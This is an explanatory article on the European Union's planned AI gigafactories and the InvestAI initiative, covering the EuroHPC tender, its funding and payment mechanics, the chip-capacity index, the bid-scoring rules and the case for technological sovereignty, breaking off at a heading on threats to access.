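# The European Union's AI gigafactories and InvestAI: public money, technological sovereignty and frontier-scale computing

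## What the gigafactories are and how the plan came about

An AI gigafactory is a very large computing site for developing and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. The European Union wants up to seven on its territory. Groups of companies, investors and public bodies would build and operate the sites, and the EU and its member states would back them chiefly by agreeing in advance to buy computing time. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the plan in February 2025, and the tender to choose the builders opened on 30 July 2026. As of 6 December 2026, no winner or location has been chosen.

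### What a cluster of AI chips does

A modern AI model consists of parameters, numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have trillions. Adjusting them takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and specialised chips (called AI processors, accelerators or GPUs, more or less interchangeably) carry out many of these operations at once. No single chip can handle a large model, so operators use very fast network links to connect thousands of chips into a cluster that works on a single problem.

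Training creates a model. Each chip processes part of the data or holds part of the model, the chips exchange results, and the cycle repeats for weeks or months. Because the chips have to wait for one another, a slow network leaves expensive hardware idle, so developers have preferred to train on chips that are close together rather than scattered across a continent. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller body of material, such as a hospital's records or a manufacturer's technical manuals, and usually needs a small fraction of the computing that the original training did. Inference is running the model to answer a user's question. A single answer takes little computing, but a service with millions of users can keep a large cluster busy all day.

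Chips differ so much in computing power that the number of chips is a poor measure of a site's capacity. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A newer chip counts as more than one. If a newer chip did the work of two and a half H100s, 40,000 of them would make 100,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it leaves out how well the chips are networked.

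In February 2025 the Commission spoke of about 100,000 newest-generation chips at each site, which became the plan's best-known number. The European think tank Open Future, in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), reported a minimum of 100,000 accelerators for the largest sites and 75,000 for the others. But the tender measures capacity against the H100, according to Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*, and the H100 is now an old chip. A consortium using newer chips could therefore reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with far fewer physical chips than the original announcement implied.

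### EuroHPC and the AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is running the tender. A joint undertaking is an EU body that pools money from the Union, its member states and industry. According to Warso and Keseru (2026) in *From Frameworks to Factories*, EuroHPC JU was founded in 2018 to buy and operate supercomputers. The EU's share of its funding comes from the Horizon Europe research programme, the Digital Europe Programme and the Connecting Europe Facility, which funds infrastructure. The participating countries must at least match that share.

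In July 2026 EuroHPC JU said 12 supercomputers had already been deployed, including JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France. However, Alice Recoque was not due until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's November notice, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), which listed JUPITER among the ten most powerful machines in the world.

For most of its history, EuroHPC JU served mainly scientists. In June 2024 the EU changed EuroHPC JU's founding regulation so that it could build supercomputing centres specifically for AI. These centres, called AI factories, have staff who help researchers and companies use them. Start-ups and small firms get this support free. EuroHPC JU selected 19 AI factories in three rounds, in December 2024, March 2025 and October 2025, and added 13 "antennas", which give regional users access to the factories.

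The AI factories are large for public science but modest for the AI industry. The Commission described 100,000 chips as around four times what the AI factories then under construction would have, which implies roughly 25,000 chips. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law that introduced the gigafactories, describes even the most advanced AI factories as capable of developing "mainly middle-range AI models". The gigafactories are meant for developing models above that range.

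The gigafactories would also change EuroHPC JU's role. Its legal mission is to "develop and operate" the AI factories, but for gigafactories it is only to support their establishment and access to them. An industry-led consortium would operate each gigafactory, with EuroHPC JU as its customer.

### From the Paris summit to the tender

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, as part of an investment initiative called InvestAI. The official announcement, the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), has that date and describes the launch as having happened "today". Press reports from Paris also placed the speech on that day. A Commission timeline gives the date as 9 February, but that was the day before the summit began. The Commission's *President von der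 Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné* (2025), published beforehand, listed the summit as scheduled for 10 and 11 February.

The Commission announced a €20 billion European fund that day for four gigafactories specialised in training the largest and most complex models. Von der Leyen compared the project to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where many countries share a particle accelerator none of them would have built alone. She also spoke of "a record of 12 AI factories" already set up, although seven had been announced by then and the Commission promised the next five "soon".

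On 9 April 2025 the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, its general programme for making Europe a leader in AI. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the plan aims to increase the continent's capacity for innovation and to use existing strengths, such as skilled people and robust industrial supply chains, to accelerate AI. The gigafactories became part of the plan's central pillar, on computing infrastructure. The Commission also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act, with the goal of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years.

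The Commission also asked who might want to build a gigafactory. By June 2025 it had received 77 proposals, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. Commission officials called the response overwhelming, and it was, given that the plan had only a handful of sites. But the call was informal and the proposals were not binding, so although they are good evidence of interest, they do little to show that the money to build existed.

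Next came the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending institution, which the member states own. The official timeline needs correcting here too. It dates a memorandum of understanding between the Commission and the bank to 22 October 2025, but they signed it in Brussels on 4 December, as Armangau (2025) reported for Euronews. On 23 October, Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) had reported an agreement, but described it as a declaration of intent. There seem to have been two documents, and the Commission's timeline gives the second the date of the first.

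In *EIB Group and European Commission join forces to finance AI gigafactories* (2025), the European Investment Bank offered advice on making proposals attractive to lenders and agreed to explore loans that could supplement public grants. Warso and Keseru confirm that the memorandum between the bank and the Commission sets no fixed contributions. By then, the plan was for up to five sites, one more than in the Paris announcement.

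EuroHPC JU still lacked the legal power to support sites of this kind. The Council, which brings together ministers of the member states, supplied it with Regulation 2026/150, adopted on 16 January 2026. The regulation contains the legal definition. An AI gigafactory is a big, up-to-date facility with enough capacity for every stage in the life of very large AI models and applications, from building them to running them for great numbers of users. It must provide

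- computing capacity optimised for AI;
- a data centre to support it, with high-capacity storage and networking;
- secure cloud access for users;
- specialised support services.

Environmentally sustainable infrastructure, in particular for energy and water, has to underpin all of this.

The regulation's definition of a gigafactory is broader than the one announced in Paris a year earlier, when the sites were to specialise in training. They must now also be able to serve finished models to large numbers of users. The definition sets no minimum number of chips. The closest the regulation comes to one is in its preamble, where the Council expected the next generation of leading models to need at least three to four times the number of the most advanced processors "currently available in the most powerful AI factories". EuroHPC JU later made that ratio a condition of the tender. A consortium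 may spread a gigafactory over several locations, even in several countries, provided that very fast networks connect them and at least one location reaches the required scale alone.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) are dated 28 July 2026, and the call opened two days later. By then the plan was for up to seven gigafactories in two size categories, with sites in at least seven member states. The total cost had grown with the number of gigafactories. The Commission estimated that each site would need at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Seven sites at that price come to €28–35 billion, which is consistent with the €30 billion reported at the launch.

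### InvestAI as money

Three quarters of von der Leyen's €200 billion was private money that companies had already pledged. The day before her speech, more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral, had announced investment pledges as the European AI Champions Initiative (Fortune, 2025). In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she welcomed the group's €150 billion and said that InvestAI could "top up" by €50 billion.

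Reuters' *EU's AI push to get 50 billion euro boost* (2025) called the remaining €50 billion "additional". It added to the companies' pledges but not to the EU budget. The Commission announced the same day that the initial funding would come from existing programmes: Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU. InvestEU is a budget guarantee that allows the EIB and other institutions to lend more than they otherwise could. Member states could contribute from the regional development money they already receive from Brussels.

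In EU finance, the verb "mobilise" refers to all the investment that public money helps to attract, most of which comes from others. The Commission had in mind a layered fund, in which investors would hold shares with different levels of risk and return and the EU budget would reduce the risk for the other investors. Even the €20 billion for gigafactories was therefore meant to include other investors' money. In its July 2026 announcement, EuroHPC JU used a similar figure, "more than €20 billion", but for the private investment that it expects public purchases to unlock.

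Warso and Keseru found that InvestAI has no line of its own in the EU budget and is built on programmes that do. In June 2026 they described the €20 billion facility as a political announcement without a finished legal or financial structure. EuroHPC JU's own funding is firmer. The regulation of January 2026 raised the ceiling on the EU's contribution by about €1.04 billion, from the €3.08 billion set in 2021 to €4.12 billion. But that ceiling covers supercomputers, AI factories and quantum technology as well as gigafactories, and the money comes from the same three spending programmes as before.

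When the tender opened, Open Future put the EU's firm commitment to the gigafactories at around €1 billion, which member states were expected to match. That is about 5% of the fund announced in Paris and 0.5% of the €200 billion. Further EU funding depends on the bloc's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The €1 billion is new funding for gigafactories, but as far as the public record shows, it comes from the existing budgets of other EU programmes.

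Nobody outside the companies and institutions involved can say with confidence what has become of the rest of the €200 billion. Neither the speech nor the Commission's announcement divided up the part of the €50 billion that was not for gigafactories. In July 2026, Open Future's guest article for the digital-rights network EDRi, *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), reported that InvestAI's structure was still unfinished and that it had raised no private capital. The Champions Initiative had grown to more than 110 organisations but had not disclosed what each investor had promised.

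Some of the companies have probably spent a good deal on AI since February 2025, but without a list of pledges, no one can check that spending against the promise or separate it from what the companies would have spent anyway. Relabelling is also a known problem in this field. Warso and Keseru give the example of a target of €1 billion a year for AI, which the Commission set in 2018 and presented again as a new milestone in its later Apply AI Strategy, with money from the same programmes.

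### Where the tender stands

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved it to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of offers was probably less serious than it sounds, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for contracts of this size have little reason to file early.

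In a second change, on 5 November, EuroHPC JU set separate deadlines for larger and medium-sized sites, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bids for the larger sites, of which there may be up to three, remained due on 3 December. Bids for the medium-sized sites, of which there may be up to four, are now due on 4 February 2027. The stated reason is that all member states need time to complete their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. EuroHPC JU also told bidders in both categories to create new submissions, citing technical reasons.

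The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to square with the regulation, which requires a member state to commit its share before the call opens. EuroHPC JU had relaxed this rule by accepting provisional commitments from countries that had not yet adopted their 2026 budgets. The November notice implies that, more than three months into the tender, at least some governments had still not made a final commitment.

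Bidding for the larger sites has closed, but as of 6 December EuroHPC JU had not announced how many bids it received. When EuroHPC JU opened the tender, it expected to select the winners in early 2027 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The winners would have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin operating. Under the Commission's timeline, construction of the first site starts in 2027. Selecting winners for the medium-sized sites in early 2027 now looks difficult, because bidding stays open until February. If evaluating the bids and signing the contracts takes until summer, those sites could open as late as the end of 2028 or the start of 2029.

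## How the public money works

The consortia that win the tender must raise the capital, buy the chips and put up the buildings without public money. Once a site is running, EuroHPC JU and the participating governments pay for compute access time, meaning hours of use of the AI chips and of the software and support around them. Such off-take agreements are common in the energy industry, where a utility may promise to buy a wind farm's electricity for many years so that the developer can borrow against the promise. The hope is that a public "anchor customer" will make banks and investors more willing to finance the rest.

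### From signature to payment

Under the tender specifications, EuroHPC JU and a winning consortium sign two contracts at the same time. A framework contract sets the general terms for six and a half years, and a first "specific contract" fixes the services and budget for the first phase. The consortium then has up to 18 months to get its first chips working. Public payments begin once the site passes a technical audit, and continue for five years at prices agreed in advance. According to EuroHPC JU's preliminary slides for bidders, *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), the operator claims payment at the end of each quarter for services already delivered.

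For one of the larger sites, the first contract is worth up to €400 million, half from the EU and half from national governments. That is €80 million a year, or €20 million a quarter. A medium-sized site gets half as much. The number of chip-hours this buys depends on the bids, but prices average €3 per chip per hour in one of EuroHPC JU's worked examples. At that price, €40 million a year would pay for about 1,500 chips running day and night.

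EuroHPC JU buys for the governments as well as the EU. Eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the tender opened, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Agence Europe named the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland among those taking part in the category for medium-sized sites.

EuroHPC JU can select a site only if the host country's government has firmly committed its share of the funding for the first phase. If a government has set aside enough for only one site, the second-best bid in that country drops out, whatever its score, and a weaker bid from a country with money left could then win. In June, EuroHPC JU told bidders that national pledges would become binding six weeks before the call closed. If that rule still holds, pledges for medium-sized sites will become binding on 24 December 2026.

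Governments must "at least" match the EU's contribution, but the two contributions will probably be equal, because EuroHPC JU scales down national pledges for a site if they add up to more than the EU's share. Governments can buy extra computing time, but only within the EU's State aid rules, which restrict the help they may give to particular companies. In answers published before the call, EuroHPC JU ruled out any role for member states in evaluating bids, because a government's purchase would look more like a subsidy if that government had helped to pick the winner. However, the participating states have seats on EuroHPC JU's Governing Board, which makes the final decision.

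### Lots, phases and sums

The tender has two categories, or lots, and each site develops in two phases. Phase 1 is the first deployment, and Phase 2 expands the site to full size. EuroHPC JU does not yet have the money for Phase 2.

| | Lot 1 (medium-scale) | Lot 2 (large-scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum capacity, Phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
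| Minimum capacity, Phase 2 (total) | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per site, Phase 1 | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, Phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| EU money for the whole lot, Phase 1 | €400 million | €600 million |
| EU money for the whole lot, Phase 2 | up to €1.6 billion | up to €2.4 billion |

Across both lots, the EU has committed €1 billion to Phase 1 and foresees up to €4 billion for Phase 2. National matching doubles these figures to €2 billion and up to €8 billion, so the public total could reach €10 billion.

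The contracts legally bind the EU only to the Phase 1 money, which comes from the budget that ends in 2027. According to EuroHPC JU, the remaining €4 billion, for Phase 2, may follow after 31 December 2027 if the EU has adopted its 2028–2034 budget and the spending programmes under it, set up a successor to EuroHPC JU, and approved the specific funding. The consortium must also have met its obligations. National contributions to Phase 2 are only indicative too.

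If the later public money never comes, the sites may be too small to count as gigafactories. EuroHPC JU requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times the capacity of Europe's most powerful AI factory, JUPITER, whose capacity it puts at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. In Phase 1, a medium-sized site would barely exceed JUPITER, and a large one would have about 1.7 times its capacity. Both would pass the threshold only in Phase 2. Bidders must submit a binding plan for the expansion, but the 12-month deadline for completing it starts only when the extra public money becomes available. A consortium could expand earlier with its own money if it had enough private customers.

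### The 17% cap

The amounts in the table are maximums. In the January 2026 regulation, the Council of the European Union also capped the EU's share at 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. With an equal national share, public funding can reach 34% of that cost.

The tender calls this cost IT CAPEX, short for capital expenditure on information technology. It covers the chips, storage, internal network and racks, the cooling and power equipment that serves them directly, and the software needed to start operating. It excludes land, buildings, general utilities and all running costs, including electricity, which is a large expense for such a site.

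In Phase 1, each site gets the fixed amount or 17% of its IT CAPEX, whichever is lower. For a large site the two are equal when

€200 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €1.18 billion.

Below that level, the 17% cap limits the payment, so a consortium that spent €800 million on computing equipment could get only €136 million from the EU. Above it, the payment stays at €200 million, and the public share of the cost falls as spending rises. With €2 billion of equipment, EU and national money together would equal 20% of the cost. For a medium-sized site, the EU payment stops rising once equipment spending reaches about €590 million.

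Some bidders may well fall below these levels, because newer chips tend to cost less for the work they do. At the Phase 1 minimum of 40,000 H100-equivalents, €1.18 billion is about €29,400 per H100-equivalent. A consortium that pays less than this and builds only the minimum will receive less than €200 million.

The cap looks even tighter over both phases. To collect the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would need about €5.9 billion of IT CAPEX. EuroHPC JU estimates the whole investment at €4–5 billion or more per site, buildings included. Even if a site cost €5 billion and all of it went on computing equipment, the cap would limit the EU's contribution to €850 million. Medium-sized sites need only about €2.9 billion of IT CAPEX to collect their full €500 million. The €5 billion of EU money is therefore best read as a maximum, which the EU would pay only if all seven sites were built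 and the large ones each cost well over €5 billion, the upper figure in the official estimate.

### What the €30 billion consists of

The launch publicity valued the programme at €30 billion. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) divides this into up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion of private investment. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) compares the €30 billion with the roughly €1 billion that the EU had committed. Matching national money brings public funding for Phase 1 to €2 billion, just under 7% of the €30 billion. Another €8 billion depends on future budgets, and the remaining €20 billion is a forecast of private investment.

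The €30 billion forecast probably comes from the 17% cap. If €5 billion is 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, the equipment costs €29.4 billion. The forecast would then be the amount the consortia must spend on equipment for every site to receive its maximum funding, and would exclude buildings and electricity.

Adding the public and private sums together is also misleading under an off-take model, because the public money arrives over five years as payment for a service, after the consortium has already paid for the site. To build €30 billion worth of gigafactories, the consortia would first have to raise close to €30 billion from their own funds, investors and lenders, and the public purchases would then help them pay it back. If governments gave grants instead, €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private capital would pay for the same construction.

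EuroHPC JU acknowledged in its launch announcement that most of the public funds would come from the next budget. Even so, under the specifications, bidders must assume in their Phase 2 business plans that the full €400 million or €800 million will arrive, with at least as much again from national governments. This makes the bids easier to compare, but every Phase 2 plan will depend on money that nobody has approved. The financial assessment, however, concentrates on Phase 1, where the commitments are firm.

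### How many chips a site would have

The tender gives all the processor figures for the sites in H100-equivalents, and EuroHPC JU expects the consortia to reach them with much newer chips. News reports of the launch generally described the sites in numbers of modern chips, so a reader would reasonably take 100,000 to mean 100,000 of the newest chips. Quartz (2026), citing the Commission, reported that each site must start with at least as many "cutting-edge AI processors" as Europe's most powerful AI facility has today, and later have three or four times as many. Agence Europe reported that a medium-sized site would start with 25,000 high-performance processors.

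The confusion goes back to the early plans. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories State of Play & Way Forward* (2025), a draft presentation from May of that year, described sites with "beyond 100 000 advanced AI processors" but named no reference chip. The tender kept the number but defined it in terms of the H100, a chip from 2022. That is much less computing power than the Commission's original promise of 100,000 newest-generation chips per site. In early 2025 Nvidia's newest system was the GB200, which EuroHPC JU now rates at 3.44 H100s per chip, so 100,000 of them would have made 344,000 H100-equivalents. But the Commission may never have meant that much. It also described 100,000 chips as about four times what the AI factories would have, and four times JUPITER's capacity is close to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

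To compare different chips, EuroHPC JU calculates an index from the manufacturers' specifications. Chips can work with numbers in several formats, from 32 bits per number (precise but slow) down to 4 bits (rough but fast). For each format, the performance score is

P = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (I × BW ÷ f) + 1 ÷ C]

where C is the speed of the chip's arithmetic, BW is the speed at which it can fetch data from memory, and I is a fixed number of operations per byte of data. The constant f is 0.001. Dividing by it multiplies the memory speed by 1,000, which allows for data that a chip reuses without fetching it again. The slower of the two parts has the most influence on P, so a chip with very fast arithmetic gains little if its memory cannot keep up. EuroHPC JU then takes a weighted sum over the formats and divides it by the H100's result, 501.08, so that the H100 scores exactly 1.

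With that index, the minimum capacities convert into physical chips as follows (rounded to the nearest hundred):

| Chip | Index | 25,000 H100-eq. | 40,000 H100-eq. | 75,000 H100-eq. | 100,000 H100-eq. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | 7,500 | 12,000 | 22,500 | 29,900 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 4.55 | 5,500 | 8,800 | 16,500 | 22,000 |
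| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | 3,700 | 5,900 | 11,000 | 14,700 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 7.26 | 3,400 | 5,500 | 10,300 | 13,800 |

A large gigafactory could therefore meet its final target with about 14,000 Vera Rubin chips. The seven sites together must reach at least 600,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2, which would take about 83,000 of these chips, fewer than the Commission originally announced for a single site.

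The index also makes new chips look somewhat better for training than they are. The 4-bit formats carry 22.5% of the weight, and the H100 scores zero on 4-bit floating point because it has no hardware for it. Developers use 4-bit numbers mostly to run finished models. In a training run that relied on 16-bit numbers, 13,800 Vera Rubin chips would probably do less work than 100,000 H100s.

The power requirements seem too high for the minimum number of chips. For Phase 2, EuroHPC JU asks for at least 120 megawatts of IT load at a medium-sized site and 150 at a large one. It lists AMD's MI455X at 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so the 14,700 needed for a large site would draw about 37 megawatts. Even if other equipment doubled that, about half of the 150 megawatts would be left over. The requirement works out at 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is roughly what an actual H100 needs with its share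 of the supporting equipment. Either the sites will be much larger than the minimum, or bidders will use a footnote that lets them propose a lower load if they can justify it.

### What the public buyers get

EuroHPC JU does not want to rent bare chips only. It divides the services of a gigafactory into three layers:

- Layer 1 is managed access to the hardware, with storage, networking and the software that distributes work among the chips. It suits expert teams that bring their own tools.
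- Layer 2 adds a ready-made environment for developing AI, so that researchers and engineers can train and fine-tune models without managing the machines.
- Layer 3 consists of finished services, such as access to models that are already running, translation and document analysis, along with safety filters and tools for checking compliance with the law. EuroHPC JU intends it for public administrations and small firms without AI specialists.

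In the first contract, half of the public buyers' computing time at a medium-sized site is for Layer 3 and half is for Layers 1 and 2. At a large site, 40% is for Layer 3 and 60% is for Layers 1 and 2. The buyers can shift this mix by up to 10% at the start and change it in later contracts. A substantial part of the public money will therefore go towards using AI models, although the original announcement was about training them.

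Training a very large model on the public share is also harder because the buyers' hours run alongside the work of the site's private customers. A large training run needs thousands of chips at once for weeks. For exceptionally heavy jobs, EuroHPC JU asks the operator to provide one undivided block of computing capacity, but only "on a best-efforts basis", which is weaker than a guarantee.

Many users of the EU's share will pay nothing. The regulation gives free access to public bodies, to companies working on certain EU-funded research, and to small and growing firms for their own innovation. According to the June slides, the public buyers can also resell their hours, which could recover some of the cost if demand from free users is low.

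### How EuroHPC JU ranks the bids

Before scoring a bid, EuroHPC JU checks that the consortium can do the work. Its members together need an average yearly turnover of more than €200 million. They must also have built and operated a data centre of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years, and earned at least €5 million from selling such services. These requirements are modest for a project that may grow to 150 megawatts, thirty times the minimum size of that earlier data centre.

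The scoring has two stages. In the first, technical quality counts for 40%, potential impact for 20% and financial feasibility for 40%. A panel of independent experts assesses the technology and the impact, and financial specialists examine the business plan. A bid needs at least 60 points out of 100 overall and a minimum on each criterion.

The second stage measures value for money. The first-stage result, X1, makes up half of the final score. A quarter depends on X2, which combines the size of the site with the quality of its services, and a quarter on X3, the price:

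final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

Multiplying this out gives the weight of each element in the final ranking:

| Element | Weight in first stage | Weight in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 40% | 20% |
| Potential impact | 20% | 10% |
| Financial feasibility | 40% | 20% |
| Size of the site | – | 12.5% |
| Quality of services | – | 12.5% |
| Price of computing time | – | 25% |

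Price therefore counts for more than any other single element. The bid with the lowest price gets 100 points for X3, and a bid that is 25% more expensive gets 80. EuroHPC JU divides each price by the chip's index before comparing bids, so a consortium with faster chips can charge more per hour and still win. For example, a bid offering Vera Rubin chips at €6.50 an hour would score better on price than one offering GB300 chips at €5.00, because the Vera Rubin chips would cost about €0.90 an hour per H100-equivalent and the GB300 chips €1.10.

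Size counts for less. Increasing the planned capacity of a large site from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2 adds five points to the final score, about as much as a bidder loses by charging 25% more than the cheapest rival. Capacity beyond 200,000 earns no more points. The Phase 2 expansion depends on future public money, so a bidder can earn points for it well before anyone knows whether the expansion will happen.

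EuroHPC JU draws up a separate ranking for each lot and signs contracts from the top down until the money runs out. Good bids that miss out go on a reserve list for 12 months, which the Governing Board can extend by up to another 12.

### Grants, purchases and who carries the risk

In the May 2025 draft, before the plan changed to a purchase, the EU and national governments would have given grants of up to 35% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. Private money, including loans, would have covered the remaining 65% or more, and all the running costs. The draft listed a guaranteed purchase of computing time only as one of the "other options".

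The 2026 regulation allowed the EU either to contribute capital or to buy computing time, with the same 17% limit on its share. In its answers before the call, EuroHPC JU still expected each consortium to choose between the two, but by July 2026 only the purchase was left. An earlier note from the Council of the European Union on the draft regulation linked the joint purchasing of computing time to the EU's general financial rules. But the final regulation still permitted a capital contribution, so those rules do not fully explain why EuroHPC JU dropped that option. It may also have done so because payments spread over five years are easier on public budgets.

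The public share hardly changed on paper, from 35% to 34%, but the money now arrives at a different time, which moves much of the risk from taxpayers to builders.

With a grant, the public would have paid early and might have lost some of the money if a site opened late or never opened. In return, EuroHPC JU would have owned a corresponding share of the computing equipment for at least five years, and the public would have received computing time in proportion to its contribution, while the consortium paid for electricity and staff. The builder would have had cash when it most needed it and would have borrowed less.

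With a purchase, taxpayers pay nothing for a site that never works. The builder has to finance everything, and it loses revenue for every month that the opening slips. Even if the site opens on time, the wait for payment makes the money worth less to the builder. If the €400 million for a large site in Phase 1 is paid quarterly over five years, from an opening 18 months after signature, it is worth about €270 million on the day the consortium signs, assuming that its capital costs 10% a year (an illustrative rate). In its earlier answers, EuroHPC JU had planned to raise the total under the off-take model to compensate for the wait. The final specifications apply the 17% limit to the purchase cost itself, apparently without any such adjustment. Unlike a grant, the payments also have to cover the cost of providing the service.

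Taxpayers take on a different risk, which is that they agree to a price now for computing that they will use until about 2033. If the market price of computing falls sharply in the meantime, the public buyers will be paying too much for hours on ageing chips. If it rises, they will have a bargain. For Phase 2, EuroHPC JU has a formula for updating the price:

new price = old price × (0.2 + 0.8 × change in inflation index × change in computing prices)

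The last term in the formula tracks what cloud companies charge for three leading AI chips. If those charges halved and inflation stayed at zero, the public price would fall by only 40%, which would partly protect the operator. The formula could also raise the price, but EuroHPC JU requires the cost per unit of performance to stay at or below its original level. It is unclear from the specifications which rule would prevail.

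It is harder to judge whether a five-year purchase is enough to persuade lenders. The public buyers are very unlikely to default, so their contract is good security for a loan. But for a large site, the firm €400 million is only 8–10% of the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC JU expects a full gigafactory to cost. The consortium has to find private customers for the rest.

Public loans could also return some of the risk to taxpayers. Under the 2025 draft, the EIB would lend money and its sister institution, the European Investment Fund, would invest equity, both within the EU's InvestEU guarantee programme. EuroHPC JU will consider the support bidders expect from these sources when it scores their financial plans. If a consortium with such a loan went bankrupt before its site opened, the public buyers would owe it nothing for computing time, but the EU guarantee might have to cover part of the EIB's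 loss.

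## The case for building: dependence as a strategic risk

Supporters of the plan accept these financial risks because they think Europe runs a larger one by relying on other countries for AI computing. In her State of the Union speech of September 2025, which Open Future quotes, von der Leyen called a European AI "essential for our future independence". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the gigafactories' computing power a "strategic necessity" when the tender opened, according to Shelton (2026), in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*. Put in order, the reasoning in their speeches and in the EU's laws and policy papers runs as follows:

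1. Advanced AI will shape economic and military power.
2. Europe has a small share of the world's AI computing and rents most of its cloud services from American companies.
3. Foreign laws and foreign governments can cut off that access or attach conditions to it.
4. Private companies will not build at this scale in Europe unless someone assures them of demand.
5. Public buyers can give that assurance, and so bring about investment that the market would not make.

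Eighteen governments have signed the joint purchasing agreement, which suggests at least some support for this reasoning. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* lists France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland among them. Nine member states are not on the list, including Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands. Signing also gives a government the chance to host a site, so a signature is weak evidence that it accepts every step of the argument.

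### What supporters think is at stake

In the preamble to Regulation 2026/150, the Council of the European Union described large general-purpose models as "dictating future economic value capture", meaning that whoever controls the models will keep much of the profit from their use. The Council also expects the regions that can build and use the next generation of models at scale to lead in innovation and attract the best people.

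The European Commission sees cloud software as a worrying precedent. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act cites an estimate by the consultancy Astères that European companies' purchases of cloud software add €264 billion a year to the American economy.

The official texts contain much less about military power. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), a policy paper from June, contains one sentence about civilian breakthroughs carrying over into security. The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), an opinion on the draft regulation, lists defence among the sectors that need large amounts of computing. The Council, which had to consult the Parliament but did not have to follow its advice, left the list of sectors out of the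 final preamble.

A sceptic could agree that dependence is a strategic risk and still ask whether Europe must train leading models itself or only use them well. The Council had both aims in mind, but they require different amounts of computing.

### How much computing Europe has

Estimates of Europe's AI computing capacity differ widely, but all are low. According to RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute*, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, while the United States had roughly 1.4 million, more than eleven times as many. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world total, down from 6–7% in early 2025. By comparison, Europe accounts for about 25% of world GDP.

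These two estimates must measure different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 5% of that is about 855,000, seven times RAND's figure for Europe. RAND presumably counts a narrower set of sites, so its ratio between Europe and America is more useful than its totals.

RAND also projects that confirmed and likely projects would bring Europe to about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030 and the United States to at least 19.4 million. The ratio of US to European capacity would fall from eleven to one to about six to one, but the absolute gap would grow from 1.3 million H100-equivalents to more than 16 million.

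The location of the chips is only part of the problem, because American companies own many of the data centres in Europe. An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, for example, adds to computing capacity in Europe but does not reduce Europe's dependence on Amazon. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

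The figures for cloud computing are firmer. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the European market. European companies more than tripled their cloud revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29% to 15%. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

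European cloud companies seem unlikely to catch up without help because they spend so much less than their American rivals. The European Commission reports that Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, made capital investments of €361 million in its whole 2025 financial year.

### Threats to access

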